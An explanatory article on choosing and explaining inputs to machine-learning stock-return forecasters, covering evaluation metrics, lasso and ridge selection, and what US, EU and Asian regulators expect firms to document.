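# Explaining feature selection in machine-learning models for financial prediction

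## Inputs, forecasts and explanations in market models

Feature selection is the choice of which measured quantities a statistical model may use. In models that forecast financial markets, these quantities (features, or inputs) describe a company, its share price or the economy. The model uses them to forecast a return, the percentage gain or loss on a stock or an index over the next day, month or year. Asset managers and academic researchers once mostly used linear regressions with a handful of inputs, but many now use machine-learning methods with hundreds. A firm that trades on the forecasts may have to explain them to clients, its own risk staff or a regulator. Much of that explanation covers which inputs the model uses, how much each matters, and why the firm chose them.

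### From candidate inputs to a trade

A fund that forecasts next month's return on several thousand stocks might begin with a list of candidate inputs. Past returns are the most familiar. A stock's return over the past year measures its momentum, and recent winners have tended to keep beating recent losers for some months. Turnover, the share of a company's stock that changes hands in a month, measures trading activity. Valuation ratios compare earnings, dividends or book value with the share price. A news-sentiment score, often produced by a language model, measures the tone of recent articles about the company. The fund's analysts align these values by date so that each forecast uses only figures that investors had when it was made.

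Analysts remove some candidate inputs before fitting a model, because the data are poor or because nobody can explain why the input should matter. The fitting method removes others by setting their weights to zero. Analysts can also fit a model with all the candidates, see which inputs it depends on most, and refit it with a shorter list.

Fitting a model means choosing parameters that bring its forecasts close to past returns. A flexible model can overfit, matching those returns very closely by reproducing accidents of the period, so its accuracy on the fitting sample is a poor guide to its accuracy next month. Walk-forward testing imitates real use. Analysts fit the model on one stretch of history, use a later stretch (the validation window) to choose settings such as the size of a network, and then forecast a period not used in either step. They record the forecasts, move the windows forward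 and repeat the process.

*Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (Barendse and Cheng, 2026) ran such a test on US stocks, following a design published by Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu in 2020. The inputs were industry labels and 846 others, made up of 94 characteristics of each company and the products of those characteristics with eight macroeconomic series. The first model used 1957–1974 for fitting and 1975–1986 for validation, then forecast each month of 1987. Each year the fitting window grew and the twelve-year validation window moved forward, until the forecasts covered 420 months and about 2.86 million stock-month pairs. Other researchers prefer a rolling window, which drops the oldest month each time it adds a new one. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) tests market forecasts this way. A rolling window lets an input's weight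 change faster when the market changes, but the weight is estimated from fewer months.

Input selection also belongs inside the walk-forward loop. Analysts who pick the twenty best inputs using the whole history, then run a walk-forward test, have already used data from the test years to build the model.

A fixed rule turns the forecasts into trades. A common rule is to rank the stocks each month by forecast return, buy the top tenth and sell short the bottom tenth (sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price). The fund then earns the difference between the two groups' returns, largely regardless of how the overall market moves.

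### Out-of-sample R-squared and the Sharpe ratio

Out-of-sample R-squared measures the forecast. It compares the model's squared errors with those of a naive forecast:

$$R^2_{OOS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat{r}_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar{r}_t)^2}$$

Here $r_t$ is the return in month $t$, $\hat{r}_t$ is the model's forecast and $\bar{r}_t$ is the naive forecast. Both forecasts use data only up to the month before. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, used the average of all past returns as the naive forecast for the US stock market. Barendse and Cheng used zero for single stocks. An R-squared of 0.4% means that the model's squared error was 0.4% lower than the naive forecast's. R-squared can also be negative. It is usually slightly negative for an input with no predictive power, because the regression must estimate one more weight, and the error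 in that weight adds to the error in the forecast.

The Sharpe ratio measures the trade. It is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of that return:

$$SR = \frac{\text{average excess return}}{\text{standard deviation of excess return}}$$

Analysts usually annualize a monthly Sharpe ratio by multiplying it by the square root of 12. Campbell and Thompson put the US market's monthly Sharpe ratio since 1871 at 0.108, which is 0.374 annualized.

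Some of Barendse and Cheng's results show how the two measures relate. The trading rule is a smoothed version of the top-tenth, bottom-tenth rule, and the Sharpe ratios are annual.

| Model | Out-of-sample R² | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.33% | 2.20 |
| Elastic net (a penalised linear regression) | 0.30% | 1.69 |
| Linear regression on three inputs | 0.20% | 0.79 |
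| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.12% | 1.47 |
| Neural network, five hidden layers | 0.08% | −0.01 |

Holding a broad index over the same years gave a Sharpe ratio between 0.52 and 0.61. A model that explains a third of one percent of the variation in returns can thus support a very good strategy, at least on paper. However, the two-layer network has a lower R-squared than the three-input regression and nearly twice its Sharpe ratio. One reason is that the trading rule depends on the order of the forecasts, mostly at the extremes, while R-squared counts the error on every stock. An input can therefore improve trading results more than forecast accuracy, or the reverse.

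The Sharpe ratios are estimates too. When Barendse and Cheng corrected them for error in the underlying forecasts, the two-layer network's ratio rose from 1.47 to 1.94. For another strategy, which used the same network's forecasts to time the S&P 500, the ratio stayed at about 0.49, but its standard error grew from 0.20 to 0.27, so the ratio was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

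### Why monthly forecasts explain so little

Most of a share price's movement during a month comes from news that nobody had when the month began. Competition among investors removes much of the movement that could have been predicted. The usual explanation, given in Chicago Booth's *Turning Weak Signals into Strong Predictions*, is that sophisticated investors have already found and exploited the easy opportunities, leaving only faint patterns.

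Campbell and Thompson worked out how large an R-squared anyone should expect. Their investor weighs expected return against variance, with a coefficient $\gamma$ for aversion to risk. Without a forecast, this investor earns an average excess return of $S^2/\gamma$, where $S$ is the market's Sharpe ratio. With a forecast, the average becomes

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

When $R^2$ is small, using the forecast raises the average return by a proportion close to $R^2/S^2$, where $S$ is the Sharpe ratio. The squared monthly Sharpe ratio is about 1.2%, so a forecast from the smoothed earnings-price ratio, with an $R^2$ of 0.43%, raises the average return by 0.43/1.2, or about 36%. Part of that gain compensates investors for taking more risk, and the calculation leaves out trading costs. With an $R^2$ of 20%, the full formula gives a more than twentyfold rise in the average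 return. Campbell and Thompson concluded that investors should suspect that a very successful monthly regression is spurious, though larger $R^2$ values are believable over longer horizons.

A low measured R-squared is still not proof that returns are nearly random. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, split a model's expected squared error into noise that no model could remove and the error made in estimating the true relation from limited data. They derived a lower bound on the estimation error, which they write as a multiple $L$ of the noise variance and can compute from the inputs alone. It tends to grow as the number of inputs rises relative to the number of months. Someone who knew the true relation would reach an R-squared of at least

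$$\frac{R^2_{OOS} + L}{1 + L}$$

so that with $L$ at 0.25, a measured value of zero implies a true one of 20% or more. For the US market return, where their own models had negative out-of-sample values, they put the true figure at 20% at least.

This is the same twentyfold gain, and it is compatible with Campbell and Thompson's argument only if investors cannot learn the relation from the history they have. The bound also assumes that the noise is independent from month to month and always has the same distribution. In real markets, volatile months cluster, so the 20% deserves some caution. Either way, an analyst choosing inputs today has only the measured fraction of a percent to go on.

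### Why this makes the choice of inputs fragile

An R-squared of 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.06 between forecast and return. Over 420 months of a single index, a useless input's correlation with the return varies by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. About one useless input in five will therefore have a correlation of at least 0.06, positive or negative. An analyst who starts with one real input and a hundred useless ones can expect about twenty of the useless ones to look as good as the real one.

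Forecasting thousands of stocks at once adds less information than the number of observations suggests, because stocks and their characteristics move together. Barendse and Cheng ranked companies by market value each month and found that 62% of pairs of stocks had ranks with an absolute correlation of at least 0.3 over time. They argue that pooling such stocks does not necessarily make the estimation error negligible.

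Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, study inputs with so little influence that they are hard to distinguish from irrelevant ones in a finite sample. They compare the lasso, which drops inputs by setting their weights to exactly zero, with ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights but drops no inputs. They prove that when every signal is weak, the lasso cannot beat a constant forecast of zero, however it is tuned, but ridge regression can. A short list of selected inputs is therefore poor evidence that the others are useless.

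Published tests disagree about which predictors work best. Campbell and Thompson tested four valuation ratios, including the dividend-price ratio, and found that only the two based on earnings beat the historical average in unrestricted monthly forecasts. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) uses the same kind of R-squared but reports that the dividend-price ratio is the only single predictor with robust out-of-sample power. The studies use different samples and lists of predictors, and when effects are this small, such differences can reverse a ranking.

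### Three questions about an input

People who ask for an explanation of a market model may be asking any of three questions. The first is which inputs pushed the forecast for a stock up or down, given the model's weights. The second is why the analysts or the fitting method chose one input over the others, which requires records of the selection, including the candidates that failed. The third is why the input should predict returns at all. That question is about investors and companies, and nobody can settle it by inspecting the model.

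The reason for including an input can contradict the explanation of a forecast, as happened in Campbell and Thompson's test of the earnings-price ratio. Value investors, in the tradition of Benjamin Graham and David Dodd's 1934 work, take a high ratio as a sign that stocks are cheap and that good returns will follow, which is the reason for trying the input. In the early 1930s the ratio was very high, but the regression, fitted to only a short history, gave it a negative weight and forecast that stocks would return less than the risk-free rate. The high ratio correctly explains the model's low forecast, but investors would have included the ratio because they expected the opposite relationship. Campbell and Thompson's remedy was to set a weight to zero whenever it had the wrong sign and to rule out negative forecasts of the excess return. These restrictions never made the out-of-sample results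 worse and nearly always improved them.

### Interpretability and explainability, global and local

Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain the model's output, if necessary by applying a separate method afterwards. A linear regression on five inputs is interpretable because a reader can look at its five weights. A deep neural network is not interpretable, but an analyst can run a second program to estimate how much each input contributed to a forecast.

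*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, defines explainability as why a model produced an output and interpretability as how it did so. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the two terms the other way round. US banking agencies define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which is close to what the paper calls interpretability. A firm that promises an "explainable" model may therefore be promising different things to different supervisors.

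Other researchers draw the boundary between interpretable models and black boxes differently. Arsenault, Wang and Patenaude (2024), in *A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Financial Time Series Forecasting*, count even a complex network as interpretable if some part of it, such as the weights it puts on different inputs, gives a user information about how it works. By this standard, a simple linear model is a black box to outsiders if its owner keeps the coefficients secret.

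Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, such as which inputs most affect its forecasts across all stocks and years. A local explanation covers a single forecast. Arsenault and colleagues expect a portfolio manager to want local explanations, to decide whether to trust a forecast or to find out what went wrong with one, and a developer to want global ones, to revise the set of inputs. An input's importance can differ greatly between the two. Turnover, for instance, might rank near the bottom over thirty years but account for most of one company's forecast in the month of a takeover rumour. Neither kind helps a manager much if dozens of inputs are equally important or the inputs have no financial meaning, so the survey suggests grouping them under themes such as momentum and volatility.

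### A small example: M1, M2 and V

Suppose a fund has three inputs for forecasting monthly returns. M1 and M2 are momentum measures from two data vendors and are identical for every stock in every month. V is a valuation ratio. Using M1, M2 or both gives an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.4%, since the second copy adds no information. Adding V raises the R-squared by 0.3 percentage points, whatever else the model contains.

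| Inputs in the model | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| M1, or M2, or both | 0.4% |
| V alone | 0.3% |
| V with M1, or M2, or both | 0.7% |

In a linear model that uses all three, only the sum of the two momentum weights affects the forecast. If the best sum is 0.10, the model can put 0.10 on M1 and nothing on M2, or the reverse, or 0.05 on each, without changing any forecast or trade. If the model uses M1 and not M2, the only reason an analyst can give is the order of the columns in the file or a random number.

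M1 does not have one obvious value either. Removing it from the full model leaves the R-squared at 0.7%, so it seems to contribute nothing. Adding it to a model that has only V raises the R-squared by 0.4 points. If the credit for momentum is split evenly, M1 gets 0.2 points, which is less than V gets, although momentum contributes more than valuation. The importance scores that analysts use to rank inputs differ in which of these comparisons they make. Real inputs are seldom exact copies, but a stock's returns over the past eleven and twelve months come close.

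## What regulators and investors ask firms to explain

A bank, a broker and a fund could all use the model with inputs M1, M2 and V, and each would have to explain different things about it. Bank supervisors ask how a bank builds, tests and controls its models in general. European market regulators want a trading firm to understand the programs that generate its orders. In the United States, a fund's adviser must above all avoid misleading its clients. Most official texts that mention explanation are guidance. Examiners may use guidance when they judge a firm, but it creates no legal duty by itself. The binding rules mostly concern testing, supervision and records.

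### Guidance for US banks

For fifteen years the main US text was SR 11-7, guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve replaced it on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, and the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. Model risk here means the possible financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. A bank's stock-return forecaster would count as a model because it applies statistical theory to turn data into estimates, but a spreadsheet that divides earnings by price would not.

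The guidance addresses the choice of inputs in both model development and validation. During development, a clear statement of the model's purpose should guide the selection of data, methods and tests. Testing may include out-of-sample and out-of-time tests and "a critical assessment of data quality, relevance, and inputs". When the bank validates the model, reviewers examine its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense. They assess and document "key modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments, and data selection".

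The agencies add that evaluating a model's theory may be important in some cases, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others. They do not define interpretability measures or name any. A bank that cannot explain why turnover should predict returns may therefore show how heavily the model depends on turnover, or compare the model with a simpler one. The agencies concede a lot here, because an importance score can show that the model uses turnover but gives no reason to expect turnover to keep predicting returns.

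The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force changes. A reviewer might ask why the model uses M1 and not its copy M2, and the bank can record that the choice was arbitrary. The reviewer might also ask how the vendor calculates M1. The agencies apply the same principles to data, parameter values and complete models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps its code and methods secret.

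The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that cannot explain its inputs therefore faces no penalty for that alone, but it would probably find it harder to defend itself after a large loss.

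The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banking organizations with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones whose models are unusually numerous or complex. Within a bank, the depth of review depends on the model's materiality, which is based on both the size of the business that relies on the model and the model's purpose. A bank that judges a small trading model immaterial may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and check whether it has become more important.

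The April changes also removed the most direct US bank guidance on explainability. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new text, rescinded the agency's 2021 handbook on model risk. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the OCC wanted banks under that handbook to decide whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use, and examiners to check that a bank's risk ratings took explainability into account. The new text has only the looser sentence about interpretability measures.

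### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, because the agencies considered both too new and too changeable. The OCC addressed them on 4 November 2026 in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The term "Super Intelligence" comes from a recent executive order and covers everything that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of those technologies". A system can therefore be "Super Intelligence" in the OCC's sense without being especially capable.

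The framework covers market activities, among other uses. For models that are neither generative nor agentic, the OCC refers examiners back to the April guidance. For generative or agentic models, it advises stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, however sophisticated the system is. The OCC considers that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By that reasoning, a program that places trades using three inputs might deserve more attention than a deep network whose forecasts go to an analyst.

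Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm summary, lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it classifies the risk of a use, along with autonomy, data sensitivity, financial impact and whether anyone can reverse the decision. The OCC's framework creates no new duties for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework does give banks an idea of what examiners may ask.

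Neither text clearly covers a news-sentiment input. Suppose a bank uses a generative language model to score news articles, then feeds the scores into an ordinary return forecaster. SR 26-2 covers the forecaster but not the language model, whose controls it leaves to the bank's own risk management. The bank may therefore explain the sentiment scores by a different standard from its other inputs, even though errors in the scores would directly affect the forecast.

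### Trading firms in the European Union

European firms that trade algorithmically must follow MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, and RTS 6, a set of technical rules that fills in the details. On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explained how it interprets these rules in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). In its announcement, ESMA (2026) described the briefing as a "nonbinding convergence tool", intended to make national regulators supervise alike.

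Whether the RTS 6 rules apply depends on what the model does. Trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any detail of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or in what quantity, even if a trader approves each order. The rules do not apply if a model only identifies an opportunity and a person then makes the trade without an algorithm. So they may cover a return forecast when another program uses it to set the size of an order, but not when a portfolio manager reads it.

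RTS 6 requires a firm's compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how its trading systems and algorithms operate, and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but ESMA takes the general-understanding requirement to mean that trading algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This reading is reasonable but modest, because a compliance officer could have a general understanding of a momentum strategy without being able to rank its inputs or say why the developers dropped one.

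Firms must also test an algorithm before they first use it and again after any material change. ESMA counts a change as material if it may alter the algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. ESMA's examples include new decision rules, use in a new market, a replacement data feed, and retraining or modifying a machine-learning component. Firms must timestamp, approve and record every material change.

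Several of these examples apply to feature selection. A firm that switches from M1 to M2 replaces one vendor's data feed with another's, so it should consider a new test even though no forecast changes. Refitting a model every year, as in a walk-forward design, counts as retraining each time, even if the list of inputs stays the same. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm could miss this drift if it compares each refitted model only with the one before it. To catch it, the firm would need to compare the current model with the last version it fully tested.

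The firm must review its algorithms and strategies once a year and issue a validation report. Its risk managers lead the work, internal audit reviews it if the firm has an audit function, and senior management approves the result. ESMA wants national regulators to check how the review deals with AI. A firm that buys its algorithm from someone else remains fully responsible for compliance and must understand and control the algorithm well enough to satisfy the regulator, even if the vendor claims trade secrecy.

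The EU's AI Act adds little to this for trading. It imposes strict duties on systems used for purposes it lists as "high-risk". In finance, the list includes credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading. ESMA notes that the list is open to review each year, so this could change. A trading system that interacts directly with the public may also have transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with AI, but these duties don't cover how developers chose the system's inputs.

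### Funds and brokers in the United States

The bank guidance does not apply to an independent hedge fund, a mutual fund manager or a broker outside a banking group. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the larger investment advisers. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, they owe clients a fiduciary duty, which includes full and fair disclosure of material facts. They must also keep certain records and adopt written policies designed to prevent violations. An adviser does not have to publish its models' inputs, but anything it tells clients about them must be true.

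Two enforcement cases show how these general duties can apply to a model's inputs and settings. In March 2024 the SEC settled with Delphia, a Toronto-based adviser that had told clients and the public that its machine-learning process used client data to help choose investments. The SEC found that it had no such capability. In January 2025 the quantitative manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. It had known for years about weaknesses that let employees alter its models without proper control, and one employee had made unauthorised changes that affected clients' returns. The SEC faulted Delphia for a false description and Two Sigma for weak oversight of changes to live models, but it did not fault either firm for using inputs that were hard to interpret.

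The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, likewise relies mainly on general rules. A broker must supervise its business with systems reasonably designed to achieve compliance. The people mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying its share-trading algorithms must pass an exam and register as securities traders. In a 2024 notice on generative AI, FINRA reminded brokers that its rules apply whatever technology they use. It added that a firm using such tools for supervision should have policies on model risk, data integrity and accuracy. A broker could meet all these duties without recording why a model uses a particular input.

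Large investors can ask for more explanation before they invest. A pension fund might want to know which groups of inputs drive returns, or how often the manager changes them. It can press for answers because it is free to invest elsewhere, but the manager may refuse for fear of revealing its strategy.

### India's black boxes and Singapore's timetable

India's securities regulator, SEBI, distinguished between white-box and black-box algorithms in a February 2025 circular on algorithms for retail investors. An algorithm is a white box if its logic is disclosed and a user could replicate it, and a black box if the user does not know the logic and cannot replicate it. Anyone who provides a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on it. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again and prepare a new report.

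SEBI's test, like the definition Arsenault and colleagues use, depends on what the user knows, regardless of how simple the model is. Replacing V with another valuation ratio would plausibly count as a change of logic and require a new report. The report must cover the algorithm, but the circular does not specify how to justify including an input.

Singapore's guidelines are broader and apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued them on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), which reports the authority's statement, gives 7 October 2027 as the effective date, with phased implementation. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the parts on oversight and risk management systems start in October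 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle start a year later.

The November 2025 proposal included explainability among the life-cycle controls, along with data management, testing, monitoring and the handling of changes. Firms were to apply each control where relevant and in proportion to the risk, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. If MAS kept that grouping in the final version, its supervisory expectations on explainability will begin in October 2028 and will leave each firm considerable room to choose its methods.

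### Less explanation in return for better performance

Supervisors have reason to be cautious about asking for too much. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed model-risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States as they stood in 2025. Only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly, but most implied it by calling for documentation and independent validation. The Emirati central bank was the strictest about purchased models, ruling that a firm must not consider one fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. In a British survey, about half the firms only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it.

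The paper points out that these guidelines generally rate complex models as riskier, and riskier models attract closer scrutiny, so the models that are hardest to explain face the greatest demand for explanation. Applying this requirement strictly could keep deep neural networks out of important uses altogether, and firms would lose whatever advantage those models have in managing risk.

As a first step, the paper suggests that developers justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a range of scenarios with very different inputs. A more consequential step would be to let supervisors grant a waiver to a model that falls somewhat short of their explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. In exchange, the firm would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, keep people in charge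 and install circuit breakers to stop it in extreme conditions. For calculating the capital that a bank must hold, the paper proposes tighter limits, such as allowing complex models only for certain kinds of exposure.

The case for the waiver is strongest where firms can measure performance well, which is difficult in return forecasting. In the test by Barendse and Cheng, the best neural network's R-squared was barely above that of a penalised linear regression, and few supervisors would call the difference unambiguous. Its lead in Sharpe ratio was larger, but that was also only an estimate. The five-layer network did worse than a regression on three inputs, which supports the doubt raised in a Canadian report, cited in the BIS paper, about whether complex models always predict better. A trading firm that wanted such a waiver would first have to show that its model's advantage was real.

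### Explanations for six audiences

The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, approaches the matter from the reader's side. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) asks to whom a firm is explaining its model, and distinguishes six audiences:

- Regulators and compliance officers need documents they can trace, evidence of who is accountable, and measures of fairness.
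- Internal auditors compare the automated system with the way people would have made the decision.
- Risk managers rely on scenarios and stress tests.
- Data scientists want to find faults in the inputs and settings.
- Traders and portfolio managers need a quick, visual account of what has changed.
- Retail customers need a short explanation in plain words that they can act on.

The momentum example shows why one report will not serve everyone. A data scientist needs to know that M1 and M2 are copies, since weight could shift between them at the next refit. A portfolio manager can usually ignore this and look at momentum's total contribution. A risk manager may be more interested in what happens when recent winners suddenly fall, or when the vendor of M1 sends bad data. The compliance officer needs a record that someone noticed the duplication and decided what to do about it.

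Some of the advice suits lenders better than funds. A rejected borrower who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan can try to earn more. A fund investor cannot change a company's valuation ratio, so a comparable explanation gives them nothing to do except perhaps sell. They can use a fair description of the strategy and the conditions in which it tends to lose money.

The CFA Institute also gives a worked example in which a tree-based model forecasts the returns of investment styles with a 100-month testing horizon. The example uses SHAP, which divides each forecast among the inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single forecast, to explain the results. The correlation between a useless input and returns varies by chance about twice as much over 100 months as over 420. A clear chart for the portfolio manager could therefore accurately describe a model that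 had learned a chance correlation.

### Turning the duties into tests

None of these texts prescribes a feature-selection method. A firm may use the lasso, a committee of analysts or a search over thousands of candidates, provided it can meet the general duties that apply to it. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors comes closest of any official body to naming a technique. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that it suggests insurers could pair complex systems with tools such as Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) or LIME, while recognising their limits. Those tools explain a model's outputs after somebody has chosen its inputs.

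Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, has come closer to asking about the inputs themselves. It examined explainability in more depth when a firm had to justify decisions to investors, clients, auditors or the regulator. It wanted to understand what drove the application and how it behaved under different conditions, so it could judge whether the results were plausible and robust. The BIS paper does not describe a standard that firms had to meet.

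A firm that wants to defend its inputs must therefore set its own tests. The seven criteria below turn the duties into questions that a reviewer can answer with evidence. "Rule" marks a binding requirement, "guidance" a supervisor's non-binding text, and "research" a criterion, or part of one, from academic or professional work. The rules are strongest on understanding and records and weakest on faithfulness and chance, although a failure on either of the last two can make a well-documented explanation worthless.

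| Criterion | Question for the reviewer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive contribution | Does the model forecast or trade better out-of-sample with this input than without it? | Guidance for testing the whole model (Federal Reserve); research for testing each input |
| Faithfulness | If the explanation ranks an input highly, do the model's forecasts change when that input changes? | Research |
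| Stability | Does the firm select and rank similar inputs when it changes the random seed, sample or period? | Research for inputs; rule for retesting an algorithm after a material change (RTS 6, as read by ESMA) |
| Protection against chance | How often would an equally wide search among useless inputs produce a result this good? | Research; guidance asks for out-of-sample tests but sets no allowance for the number of candidates tried |
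| Economic rationale | Did the analysts write down why the input should predict returns, and in which direction, before they tested it? | Research; guidance treats theory as important for some models only (Federal Reserve) |
| Understandability | Can the intended reader correctly describe what the model does and which inputs matter most? | Rule for a general understanding among compliance staff (RTS 6); research for other audiences (CFA Institute) |
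| Traceable records | Can an outsider reconstruct which inputs the firm tried, dropped and changed, when, and who approved it? | Rule for material changes to trading algorithms (RTS 6); guidance for documenting data selection (Federal Reserve); research for recording failed candidates |

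## Choosing inputs while the model is fitted

Regulators let the firm choose its selection method, and the method largely determines what reason the firm can give for keeping an input. Selection methods fall into three families. Filters score each input before the forecasting model is fitted. Wrappers fit the model on many sets of inputs and keep the set that gives the best forecasts. Embedded methods, such as the lasso, choose inputs while fitting the model.

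### Filters and wrappers

The simplest filter ranks inputs by their correlation with the following month's return. It misses relationships that rise and then fall. If stocks with very high and very low turnover both do badly, turnover's correlation with returns may be close to zero even though turnover is informative. Mutual information measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the return, so with enough data it would detect this pattern. But it is harder to estimate than a correlation, especially from data as noisy as returns. Either filter shows only that an input, considered alone, was related to past returns.

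Scoring inputs singly gives M1 and M2, the two identical momentum measures, the same high score. Minimum redundancy with maximum relevance (mRMR) corrects for this. It builds the list one input at a time, always adding the candidate $j$ with the highest value of

$$\text{relevance}(j) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} \text{redundancy}(j,k)$$

where $S$ is the set of inputs already on the list and $|S|$ is their number. Relevance can be the absolute correlation with the return, and redundancy the absolute correlation between two inputs. An R-squared of 0.4% for momentum means a correlation of about 0.063, and V's 0.3% means about 0.055. M1 therefore goes first. M2 then scores 0.063 − 1, or −0.937, while V, which is unrelated to momentum, scores 0.055 and goes second.

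The method works less well when real inputs overlap a little. Suppose a profitability ratio is as relevant as V but has a correlation of 0.2 with M1. Its score is −0.145, while a column of random numbers would score higher, at about zero. Relevance is so small in return data that modest overlap can outweigh it, so analysts may need to give the redundancy term a smaller weight.

Wrappers test whether an input improves the model's forecasts, which is what the firm cares about. Trying every subset is rarely possible, since twenty candidates already give 1,048,576 subsets. Forward selection starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds the one that most improves forecasts for the validation window. Backward elimination starts with all the inputs and repeatedly removes the least useful. On the fund's three inputs, forward selection would add one momentum measure, then V, and then stop, because the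 second momentum measure wouldn't improve the forecasts. Forward selection can miss two inputs that help only when used together. A wrapper also makes so many comparisons that the chosen subset may have scored best by luck, so the firm needs to test it on a later period that wasn't used in the search.

### How the lasso sets a weight to zero

The lasso chooses the weights $\beta_j$ that minimise

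$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(r_i - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

The first term measures forecast errors over $n$ observations, where $r_i$ is the return and $x_{ij}$ is the value of input $j$. The second term penalizes the size of the weights, and analysts usually choose the penalty $\lambda$ by testing several values on the validation window. Ridge regression replaces the second term with $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2$.

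When the inputs are uncorrelated and all variables are measured in standard deviations, an input's unpenalized weight equals its correlation with the return. The lasso moves that weight towards zero by $\lambda$ and stops if it reaches zero. Ridge divides it by $1+\lambda$. The table uses one momentum measure, V, and turnover with a correlation of 0.020.

| Input | No penalty | Lasso, λ = 0.03 | Ridge, λ = 1 |
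|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.063 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| V | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Turnover | 0.020 | 0 | 0.010 |

Raising turnover's weight slightly above zero would reduce the error term by 0.020 per unit of weight, but the lasso penalty would add 0.03 per unit, so the weight stays at zero. Turnover keeps a small weight under ridge, because the ridge penalty grows with the square of the weight and is almost zero when the weight is tiny. The lasso therefore keeps an input because it reduced the error by more than the penalty, given the other inputs in the model. This explanation depends on $\lambda$, since at 0.06 the lasso would also drop V.

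This arithmetic may also explain why Shen and Xiu found that the lasso performs so poorly when signals are weak. Over 420 months, the largest correlation between any of a hundred useless inputs and the target would typically be about 0.13. A penalty high enough to remove all of those inputs would also remove momentum and valuation.

### Near-copies

When two inputs are exact copies, the lasso penalty is the same however the weight is divided between them, so the fit does not determine which one to keep. When they are near-copies, it does, but very little new data can change the result. Suppose two momentum measures, M1 and M2, have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and correlations of 0.063 and 0.062 with returns. With $\lambda$ at 0.03, the lasso keeps M1 and drops M2. If a few new months raise M2's correlation with returns to 0.064, the lasso keeps M2 and drops M1. The forecasts hardly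 change, but the list of selected inputs does.

Ridge spreads weight evenly over copies of an input, because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which is smallest when the copies share the weight equally. The elastic net combines the ridge and lasso penalties, so it can keep correlated inputs together while removing weak ones. Another remedy is to group related inputs in advance and select whole groups. Buch and colleagues, who study regularised regression for problems such as finding clinically relevant predictors, argue that this is more appropriate when related information is spread over many features. A fund that put M1 and M2 in a momentum group could then justify keeping momentum without having to defend one vendor's version of it.

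### Models a person can read

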